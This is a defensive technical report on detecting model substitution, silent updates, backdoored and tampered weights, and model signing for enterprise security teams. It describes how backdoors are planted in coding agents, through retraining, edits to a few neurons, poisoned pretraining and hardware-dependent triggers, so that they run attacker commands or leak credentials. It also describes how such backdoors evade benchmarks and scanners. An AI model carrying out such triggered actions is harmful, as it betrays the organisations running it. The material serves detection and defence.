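*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this situation. The customer runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how improbable each of the service's answers is. A different setting makes the whole batch somewhat more or less probable, while a substitute model produces individual answers that are very improbable. The test corrects for the shift in the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still unusually improbable. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than any of 16 to 19 legitimate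 configurations would normally produce.

The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 endpoints that served the model they advertised. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting a substitute model that supplied 10 per cent of the answers, in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and request type. It did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run on the developer's own platform. With long answers, the chance of detecting that substitute was at most 7 per cent, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. The test also requires the model's weights, so it does not work for closed models such as Claude or GPT.

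The same experiments show how easily honest differences can mislead a test:

- **Sampling settings.** Some providers apply a penalty that discourages the model from repeating itself. When the researchers left such penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27 per cent of audits with short answers.
- **Compression.** Providers often store weights at lower precision to save memory. With short answers, the test let heavily compressed models pass. With long answers, it flagged one endpoint with no other known peculiarity in 13.5 per cent of audits.
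- **System prompts.** One provider openly adds its own system prompt to each request. The test flagged its endpoint in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones, although the provider was apparently running the advertised model.

Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found the same problem with a test that needs only 250 requests and stored answers from the official service, not the model's weights. The test caught most complete swaps among 16 models, but it could also raise an alarm when only the configuration had changed.

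An alarm from any of these tests therefore means that something between the customer and the weights is different. This is still useful to a SOC, because an altered system prompt may also be an incident. If the provider cooperates, the customer can reduce the uncertainty caused by randomness in the model's answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests that compare sets of answers with checks in which both sides use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. With the same seed, the same model should make nearly the same choices, so randomness can account for much less of any difference between the answers.

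### Silent updates

To check only whether the model has changed since its approval, a customer can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints this way every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token (a word or part of a word), and recorded the probabilities the service reported for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because providers process requests in batches of varying size and on different machines. A lasting shift suggests that the provider changed the model, its software or its hardware.

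The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints and asked some of the providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned the probabilities it needs.

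A second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needed only the text of the answers to detect changes. The researchers looked for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the model makes it favour one of them. Over 23 days they monitored 53 endpoints and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, recording that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The company had announced the change, but a customer who did not read the changelog would have seen the old name still working.

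Ordinary software tests can also detect such changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, although sampling could also explain a single failure.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Even a provider with full access to its own servers can take weeks to notice that its models are answering differently. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in how the company ran its Claude models, none of which was an attack or a deliberate change to the models.

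The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault worse, and by 31 August it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the correction on all platforms two weeks later.

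Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. A SOC faces a similar problem when it has to match an alert with a record of changes. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

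A customer would have been even less likely to find the routing fault, which affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock. If the insurer had sent 200 independent test prompts at the peak, there would have been about a 70 per cent chance that none reached a wrong server.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes, including a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Anthropic released the line on 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with it. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 per cent drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The company says users' reports allowed it to find and fix all three problems.

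### How many canary prompts are enough

A modest weakening of a model's refusals is much harder to detect with canary prompts than the crude change to Grok in May 2025 would have been, as an example with invented figures illustrates.

The insurer has a set of test prompts that its assistant should refuse. The approved model refuses 98 per cent of them, and an altered version refuses 90 per cent. The insurer sends 20 prompts in each round and raises an alarm if it gets 17 or fewer refusals. The approved model causes a false alarm in about 0.7 per cent of rounds, which is tolerable, but the altered model triggers the alarm in only 32 per cent of rounds.

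With 200 prompts and an alarm at 190 or fewer refusals, the false alarm rate stays below 1 per cent and the test catches the altered model in more than 99 per cent of rounds. If the insurer runs one round a day, it can expect two or three false alarms a year.

These figures assume, among other things, that the insurer knows the approved model's refusal rate exactly. If the true rate is 96 per cent, the 200-prompt test raises a false alarm in 28 per cent of rounds. The insurer therefore needs to run the test many times on the approved model before it sets the threshold. It also needs a reliable way to count refusals, because a program that mistakes a few polite refusals for answers lowers the measured refusal rate.

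The calculation also assumes that each prompt is an independent trial with the same chance of refusal, but a model refuses some prompts every time and answers others every time. False alarms are therefore rarer than calculated, but an altered model that passes a 20-prompt test today will probably pass the same test tomorrow. The insurer can learn more from a fixed set by comparing the results prompt by prompt. If the model suddenly answers five prompts that it has refused every day for months, that is suspicious even though the total number of refusals has barely changed.

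The calculation also assumes that every request reaches the altered model. If only one in ten does, the average refusal rate falls to just 97.2 per cent, and the 200-prompt test raises an alarm in about 6 per cent of rounds. Only a fall in refusals triggers the alarm. Zhang and colleagues found that some resold models gave less harmful answers than the official ones, so the insurer should also investigate an unexpected rise in refusals. Canary prompts, like standard benchmarks, will usually miss a backdoor.

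If a guardrail blocks the canary prompts before they reach the model, the test doesn't measure the model's own refusals, so the insurer needs one set of prompts that goes through the guardrail and another that bypasses it. A dishonest provider might also recognise the prompts and send only those to the right model, a risk that Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge for their one-letter prompt. The prompts should therefore look like ordinary traffic and use the same account as the assistant. But the provider's monitoring may flag 200 harmful requests a day from that account as abuse, so the insurer should warn the provider or choose milder prompts, such as requests for another customer's claim history.

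### From the test to the SIEM

Companies do run tests of this kind, but mostly to check quality. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes automated tests that block a release if the results are worse than the latest baseline. When the researchers removed key safety constraints from a support-ticket assistant, the pass rate on policy checks fell by more than 90 percentage points, and 60 samples from each of two datasets were enough to block the release. Tests before a release can't catch changes made afterwards. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of tests whenever the provider, model version or prompt changes. The tests check for weakened refusals, among other things. A secret swap would not trigger them, because nobody would know the model had changed.

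A daily schedule solves that problem. *PRISM* (2026), a system for company chatbots, reruns all its tests every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, PRISM writes a revised prompt and sends it to the chatbot's operator for approval. This is sensible for ordinary drift, but it could hide an attack. If somebody had swapped the model, the revised prompt might make the tests pass again while the wrong model stayed in service, and the SOC would never hear about it.

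The machine learning or quality team is probably best placed to write and maintain the tests, because it knows how the assistant ought to behave. Somebody also has to arrange for the results to reach the SIEM. After each round, the test program can write a log entry with the time, the model's name, the version of the test set, the number of refusals and a link to the answers. The SIEM does not need the prompts and answers themselves. The SOC needs one detection rule for results outside the normal range and another for results that stop arriving.

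An analyst who receives the alert can first repeat the round to rule out chance. She can then check whether the insurer changed the system prompt, the guardrail or the endpoint, and read the provider's changelog and status page. If the insurer buys access through a gateway, she can also send the same prompts directly to the model's maker. Normal results from that test would suggest that the problem is in the gateway.

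If none of this explains the change, the analyst has to ask the provider, which may refuse to answer, as Lambda and Nebius AI did. Meanwhile, the insurer can move the assistant to another provider or disable its riskier tools. A contract requiring the provider to announce model changes and answer security questions would help more than a better statistical test, because the analyst still needs to know whether anyone authorised the change, which a test can't show.

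## Backdoored weights and what scanning finds

Canary prompts, like other ordinary tests, usually miss a backdoor because they do not contain its trigger. A customer who rents a model can do little more than send prompts, but a company that runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can also examine the files. In autumn 2026, several groups of researchers published new ways to hide backdoors in such files, and some measured how often a defender would find them.

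### Malicious code and malicious weights

An attacker can put ordinary malware into a model file or its metadata so that it runs when somebody loads the model, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The risk depends partly on the file format. Files in Python's pickle format can include instructions that run during loading, while the newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Existing malware scanners look for such code, and Microsoft offers this scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its AI platform. If an infected file gets through, the SOC may still see the server start an unexpected program or connect to an unfamiliar address.

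A file with a backdoor in its weights may contain no malicious code. The attacker has only changed some of the numbers, so a malware scanner will correctly pass the file.

If the insurer's assistant just drafts letters, a backdoor can only change what they say, perhaps by recommending approval of any claim that mentions a certain garage. A backdoored agent can do far more damage because its harness, the software around the model, carries out the commands the model writes. One short command can download a script from the attacker's server and run it with the agent's permissions. The script is not on the insurer's systems until the command runs, so no scan of the model file could have found it.

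### Backdoors trained into coding agents

*Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), a team that included three of the same researchers, measured how reliable such backdoors can be. They trained backdoors into two open-weight models and ran the models in three coding harnesses. The trigger was in text that a tool returned to the agent, so the user's own request could be innocent. The most successful backdoor worked 96.2 per cent of the time.

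The backdoor training at first made the models worse at coding, but a second round of training recovered most or all of the loss. Some poisoned models beat the clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a company that chooses between downloaded models by their scores could pick a poisoned one.

The malicious command looked like any other valid tool request to the harness. But these models write out their reasoning before they act, and the backdoor almost never worked unless Syros and colleagues trained the model to mention the trigger in that reasoning. A company that logs its agents' reasoning along with their commands might find the mention during an investigation. Writing a detection rule for it would be harder, because defenders won't know the wording in advance and another attacker may find a way to make the backdoor work without it.

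Attackers can also poison training data much earlier, during pretraining, when developers first train a model on a huge collection of mostly public text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors that came from a small amount of poisoned pretraining text and persisted through later training on clean data. A company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own documents will remove a backdoor.

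Planting a backdoor does not require a large laboratory. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in a small model using an open base model, a public dataset and one rented graphics processor. The researchers ran the model through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and the model handed over a project's credentials once the trigger appeared.

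### Seven edited neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that plants backdoors by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining the whole model. Neurons are the small units that carry out a model's calculations, and many are dormant, meaning that the model's answers barely change without them. Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons in the last layer so that they stay almost inactive until the trigger appears and then force the model to produce the attacker's command. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, discovered the core idea in February 2026, which suggests that an attacker with similar tools might not need much expertise.

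The researchers used 23 example transcripts to edit seven of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for command-line work. The edited model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8 per cent of about 1,000 test transcripts that contained the trigger, and in none of about 2,100 that did not. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, was harder to compromise, with a success rate of 51 per cent using 23 examples and 83.7 per cent using 2,393.

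These figures come mainly from recorded transcripts, so they don't measure how often a complete attack on a working agent would succeed, though at least one has. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent spent three turns repairing a server as instructed. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. Engineers see that error often, and few would think to include it in a safety test.

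Benchmark scores were little help in detecting the edits. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be chance.

The attacker needs to change the stored weights. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access. A SOC could notice the edit without understanding what it does. Approved model files rarely change, so a rule that fires when anything other than the deployment pipeline writes to them should raise few false alarms. The rule won't help if the model already had the backdoor when the company downloaded it.

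### Asking AI agents to inspect the weights

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could find the edits. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a collection of 114 edited and 103 clean models, one at a time, with up to two hours for each. The agents could examine the weights and run the model, but they had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger.

Astra identified 83 of the edited models and wrongly flagged one clean model. It never called an edited model clean, but it reached no verdict on the other 102 clean models, so it could not have approved any model for use. Opus approved 96 clean models and wrongly flagged two others. It also approved 47 edited models, so a third of the models it approved had a backdoor. That proportion would be far lower in a real company, where nearly every model is clean, but an attacker's model would still have about a 41 per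 cent chance of approval.

The researchers then turned some of the signs the agents had looked for into a fixed statistical test based on five measurements of the last layer, such as whether any neuron has unusually large weights or strongly favours a particular token. The test flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4 per cent) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent). It requires the model file but not a clean copy for comparison, and the measurements take far less computing than an agent's two-hour inspection.

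Suppose the insurer scans 200 model files a year and one has a Lazarus backdoor. The test will probably find it, but at that false alarm rate it will also flag about 19 clean files. An analyst can't settle these alerts by calling an administrator, because nobody can read the weights and say what they do. The false alarm rate was also measured on only 31 clean models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 per cent.

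The 91.4 per cent is probably optimistic too. The edited models used to build the test and those used to evaluate it were all Lazarus variants of the same three originals. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the test works on other kinds of edit. An attacker who has read their paper would also know which measurements to keep within the normal range.

### Comparing a model with its original

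Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says reliable detection requires comparison with the original, unmodified weights. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

If the insurer uses a downloaded model unchanged, all its weights should match the original's, and any difference needs an explanation. Fine-tuning and compression complicate the comparison because they legitimately change much of the file. Lazarus still tends to stand out because it changes a few neurons greatly, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. The insurer's machine learning team would have to do this analysis, since few SOC analysts could interpret the result.

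Backdoors from malicious fine-tuning, such as those in *Kerkoporta*, would probably not stand out in the same way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests more refined methods of interpreting the differences on a model with a backdoor that makes it mention whales. The best method easily found the backdoor in the ordinary version of the model. It missed the backdoor in two versions where the researchers had disguised the change, although both still mentioned whales in at least 95 per cent of responses to triggered prompts.

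The comparison also assumes the original is clean. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, the developer's official release already contains it, and a perfect match with that release doesn't rule it out.

A team that finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a scan that could recover a working trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights. The researchers then restored every scanned weight to its original value, but the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. Repair worked better in *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in the built-in memory of some newer models. Replacing the affected memory output with clean values cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.15 per cent or less, but the model was small and experimental, and the researchers knew exactly where to look. A company that finds a backdoor should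 replace the whole model.

Scanning also has a theoretical limit. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recounts cryptographers' proofs that, in some kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights can detect. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and nobody seems to have extended them to large language models. They are still a reason to doubt any vendor who promises a scanner that finds every backdoor.

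### Microsoft's trigger scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoned examples used to train it. The scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests those fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger attracts an unusual share of the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input) and makes its output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact wording.

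The scanner needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model many times, but no clean reference copy or further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected the backdoor in 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In another six models the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, about half as many as the larger Qwen model that Zeng and colleagues edited.

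Two outside groups have since had much less success with it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in a model they had poisoned themselves, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), the scanner never recovered the trigger, because part of the backdoor was in compromised hardware and the weights alone were harmless. The first result is more worrying, since Microsoft never said that the scanner could examine hardware, but the scanner can find little in any model that has not memorised its poisoned training examples. It would presumably work poorly on Lazarus for the same reason, as an attacker can make those edits with few examples or none.

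Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method, which compares the suspect model with a clean model that need not be the suspect's original version. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal calculations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for those where the calculations still differ. One of their backdoors was activated by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts about Harry Potter produced large differences even when they did not activate the backdoor.

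The result is a ranking of suspicious topics, which an analyst then has to investigate. The researchers scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a model with an arbitrary string as its trigger scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The lower score is expected because ordinary prompts about a subject can come close to a meaningful trigger but rarely resemble a meaningless string.

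Investigators who know what a backdoor does may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for the circumstances that set off a known malicious behaviour, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic models. A SOC may therefore see an agent behave badly and still be unable to explain why.

### Add-on weight files

Many companies customize a model with a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server loads on top of the base model. One base model can have dozens of adapters from different teams or outside suppliers. A backdoor in an adapter doesn't change the base model's file, so that file's checksum still matches. Each adapter therefore needs its own entry in the baseline.

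CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment, so it would suit a company that already requires approval for new adapters. However, someone would have to check every adapter, including those that a team downloads for a quick experiment.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows how much detection can depend on the test prompts. The researchers put 21 prefixes in front of their prompts and watched for changes in behaviour. One prefix was the actual trigger, which looked like a reference to an internet standard, and five others resembled it. Removing the trigger from the set made no difference, because the five similar prefixes still exposed the backdoor. With all six removed, the test could miss the weaker backdoors. It is still unclear how a defender who doesn't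 know the trigger should choose prefixes.

### Identical weights on different hardware

In *Weight2Shell* (2026), researchers at the security company CertiK typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex. When the model behind it ran on a Mac, the calculator program opened. When the same model ran on an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in data centres, Codex only returned a polite greeting. The weight files on the two machines had matching checksums.

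The difference arose because computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, and some hardware and software round extremely small numbers to zero. In one of CertiK's checks, the Mac returned zero for all 4,096 multiplications of such numbers, while the A100 got them all right. The researchers trained the model so that this discrepancy determined whether it asked to run a command.

A company that tests a model in a data centre and then installs it on employees' laptops could therefore approve a model with a backdoor that was inactive during the test. CertiK advises auditing a model on the machines where it will run, which means repeating the tests after a move to new hardware, even if the model file has not changed. The backdoors described here had to be trained in deliberately, so they are no reason to suspect every difference between two machines.

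### Backdoors in live systems

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a backdoor in the weights of a model that a company had deployed. The working examples come from researchers. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus. The closest public case may be from 2023, when the company Mithril Security edited a model to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This was a demonstration, and the model performed normally on standard benchmarks. MITRE's "Demonstrated" grade for poisoned weights fits this record.

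The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there have been none. Banerjee points out that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage, and that victims are reluctant to admit they were compromised. Most of the detection methods described here are also less than a year old, so few companies can have used them to search their models. A SOC with limited time should probably still prioritize stolen keys and deleted guardrails, since attackers are known to steal keys and rules for detecting deleted guardrails already exist.

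### Provenance and the commands an agent runs

In joint guidance on open-weight models published in October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that companies running these models may have to supply controls that an AI provider would otherwise handle. As Markovic reports, they advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming that the file is the one its developer published before testing what it does. If a model has no cryptographic signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. According to the guidance, merging or compressing a model, like fine-tuning it, can also weaken its refusals without affecting its performance, so a SOC may find damaged safeguards in a model that nobody attacked.

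Provenance checks would not have protected a company from a developer's own poisoned release, so the SOC also needs to monitor what its agents do. Zeng and colleagues recommend logging commands, file changes and network calls, limiting agents' permissions, and requiring approval for consequential actions. Microsoft also recommends running agents' code in isolated environments and restricting outbound traffic. When a backdoored agent downloads and runs a script, the server records a new program and a connection to an unfamiliar address, and the SOC's detection rules may already cover that combination. If the agent can reach only approved addresses, the download fails and the blocked attempt can raise an alert.

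The analyst then has to work out why the agent did it. Prompt injection is the more likely cause, so she first searches the text the agent received for hidden instructions. If she finds none, the machine learning team can replay the same text to the suspect model and to a trusted copy of the original, on the same type of hardware and with the tools disconnected. If the suspect model writes the command in, say, 19 of 20 replays and the original never does, that would be strong evidence that somebody altered the weights, even if nobody can identify the trigger. If both models write it, the cause may be an injected instruction that the analyst overlooked or a backdoor in the original release.

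The replay is possible only if the company kept everything the agent received, including the output of its tools. It also works only for behaviour that somebody noticed. A backdoor that makes the claims assistant favour one garage doesn't start a new program or contact an unfamiliar address, so an audit of claims payments would be more likely to find it than the SIEM.

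## Signing model files and checking the weights in memory

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise confirming where a model came from before testing its behaviour, which works best when developers sign their models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts*, released on 18 November 2025 (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025), explains how to do this and recommends a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Signing protects a model until a server loads it, when an intruder can change the copy of the weights in memory without touching the signed files.

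### From hashes to a signature

A large model consists of many files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Signing and checking them takes four steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of each file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. Before loading the model, the customer's software checks the signature, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest.

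The check passes only if every hash matches. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers one signed manifest to a signature on each file because separately signed files can become inconsistent with each other. Hashing the files individually still lets a computer process several at once, and it lets a customer who uses only the safetensors version of a model skip the pickle version.

Anyone can sign a model, including an attacker, so the customer has to specify whose signature to accept. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) gives a command in which the customer enters the signer's expected identity and the service that confirms it. The check fails if anyone else signed the model, even if their signature is valid.

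Someone who steals a developer's private key could sign a malicious model with it. To reduce this risk, the OpenSSF tool can use Sigstore, a free signing service that issues a short-lived certificate each time the signer logs in. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log that nobody can rewrite, according to PyPI's *Model Signing*. A company that signs its own models this way could have its SOC raise an alert for any log entry under its name that doesn't match a planned release.

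The coalition recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. If the insurer fine-tunes a downloaded model, the developer's signature no longer matches, and the insurer has to sign the new version itself. Duties should be separated, as with prompt changes, so that the engineers who can write to the model store do not also control the signing key.

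### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer approved, but not that the model is safe, because a developer can unknowingly sign a model that has a backdoor. A version that the developer has withdrawn may also still have a valid signature, so the insurer's policy has to specify the version.

*BadEngram* tests such a check on a full-size model. The check accepted the original, rejected a tampered copy and correctly identified the six blocks of weights that had been changed. The researchers note that the check would miss a model that was malicious when signed, a compromise of the signing system and any change made after verification.

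The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign some files, such as the weights, but not templates and other supporting files. Such a signature would not reveal an edited template, and neither would a checksum of the weights alone. Signing and verifying the whole bundle prevents this attack, but the paper says this is rare on open model hubs.

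Many people run a compressed copy of a model, often made by someone other than its developer. The developer's signature covers the original weights, not the copy. A customer could check that a copy is faithful by compressing the signed original in the same way and comparing the two files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough about the software and settings for anyone to do this from the published information alone.

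The problem seems fixable. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor, after working out two missing settings. Without an exact match, a customer has to judge whether small differences are due to tampering. In their tests, scattered tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass as ordinary variation, and a targeted edit evaded their statistical check.

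The person who compressed the model could sign the copy, but the signature would show only who published it, not whether they had added a backdoor. The insurer's safest course is to download the signed original, verify it, compress it in-house and sign the result.

### The cost of checking 140 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If a server reads and hashes 2 gigabytes a second, the check takes 70 seconds. The delay is negligible for a server that loads its model once a week. It matters more to a company that starts extra servers whenever demand rises, because each new server is unavailable for about a minute longer.

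The assumed speed is realistic for an ordinary processor. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that checking 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours, which works out to 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second. Some software is much slower. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds. At the same rate per weight, hashing the 70-billion-weight model would take about 19 minutes.

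Repeating the check continuously is awkward because a server that ran it every five minutes would spend 23 per cent of its time rereading the files. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that checks a running model every 30 seconds and sends alerts to a web address. At 2 gigabytes a second, two more checks would be due before the first had finished.

The insurer has little reason to reread the files that often. An alert for unexpected writes to the model files, as suggested for Lazarus, uses far fewer resources and gives an earlier warning. Rereading the files on disk also does not check the copy in memory.

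A more useful improvement is to check the weights where the model will run. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In a conventional check, the main processor hashes the files before the server transfers the weights to the GPU, so an attacker could change them in between. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU as the model loads, and was up to 269 times as fast as a check on the main processor. Sentry is designed to catch tampering before the weights reach GPU memory, so the server would need another method to detect later changes.

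### Weights changed after loading

In October 2026, Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring, demonstrated a change of this kind in its laboratory. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) ran a small language model twice from the same file and asked it the same question each time. In one run, a malicious Python library edited the weights in GPU memory, and the model gave a fundamentally different answer. The file on disk did not change, so a signature check would have passed both times.

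Stealthium's library edited the model each time it started, using Rank-One Model Editing, a published technique that changes one block of weights to alter a model's output about a chosen subject. Mithril Security used the same technique for its 2023 demonstration but edited the model before uploading it.

Security software on a server usually looks for programs that open files, start other programs or contact the network. According to Stojaczyk and Tinoco, the edit did none of these things. It was a few extra calculations on a GPU that was already running the model.

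Stealthium's sensor links each calculation sent to the GPU with the Python code that requested it, so an analyst could see that an unfamiliar library was involved. The company is also developing a way to detect the changed weights themselves, which it calls "on-going research". The demonstration shows that detection is possible on a small model in a laboratory. A busy server sends its GPU a huge number of calculations, so a SOC would want to know how many false alarms the sensor raises in normal service before relying on it.

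The malicious library may be easier to find than the edit. An attacker first has to get code into the program that runs the model, for example through a compromised software package. Stojaczyk and Tinoco mention two Python packages, LiteLLM and lightning, that attackers altered in spring 2026 to steal credentials. The insurer could keep a list of approved packages and their hashes, and raise an alert when a server loads anything else. This would miss code that exists only in memory, such as a hidden payload Sysdig found in a plugin for a chatbot interface.

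Another option is to check the loaded weights a few at a time. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system for models on customers' devices, in which a protected timer regularly triggers a check of a few layers. The system is mainly meant to protect the developer's intellectual property, but the same approach could reveal tampering.

Suppose the insurer's model has 80 layers and an intruder has altered one. A program that checks four random layers every minute has a 5 per cent chance of checking the altered one each time. The chance that it has found the altered layer passes 50 per cent after 14 minutes and reaches 99 per cent after an hour and a half. Each round covers about 7 gigabytes instead of 140. The program has to choose the layers unpredictably, or an intruder could restore the original weights just before a check and then alter them again.

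*SILK* (2026) proposes building the check into AI processors. The design stores small check codes within the compressed weights. The processor verifies the weights as it reads them and holds back its results until the check is complete. This would almost eliminate the delay between checking the weights and using them, but it requires new processors, so a SOC can't add it to the servers it already has.

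### Attestation by the hardware

A program that checks the weights is of little use if an intruder controls the server it runs on, because the intruder can make it report that the weights are unchanged. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this with signed evidence from the machine about what it loaded.

The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the server cannot read or change. It hashes the software that starts there and signs the result with a key built into the chip. If that software also hashes the model's weights, the signed evidence can include that hash. A separate computer compares the evidence with the approved values. The insurer could refuse to send customers' files to any server whose evidence did not match.

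The protection has to extend to the GPU, where the weights are used. Intel's Spoczynski and Melara had GPU hashing by October 2025, but they said hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification would depend on a future Intel technology. They also warned that attackers may try to compromise the firmware, imitate the protected hardware or extract the signing keys.

Even if attestation works perfectly, it covers only what the hardware measured. If the insurer had unknowingly approved a software package containing Stealthium's malicious library, the evidence would match the approved values, and the library could still edit the weights. The evidence would also not include a library loaded after the measurement, so the insurer has to request fresh evidence regularly, and the protected software has to record any code it loads later.

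Attestation could be particularly helpful to customers who rent a model, since they can't inspect its files. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an answer to the model version, settings and retrieved documents used to produce it. The paper lists this as a capability that investigators still lack. The provider would have to supply the record, but with it the insurer would not have to infer a model swap from hundreds of test answers.

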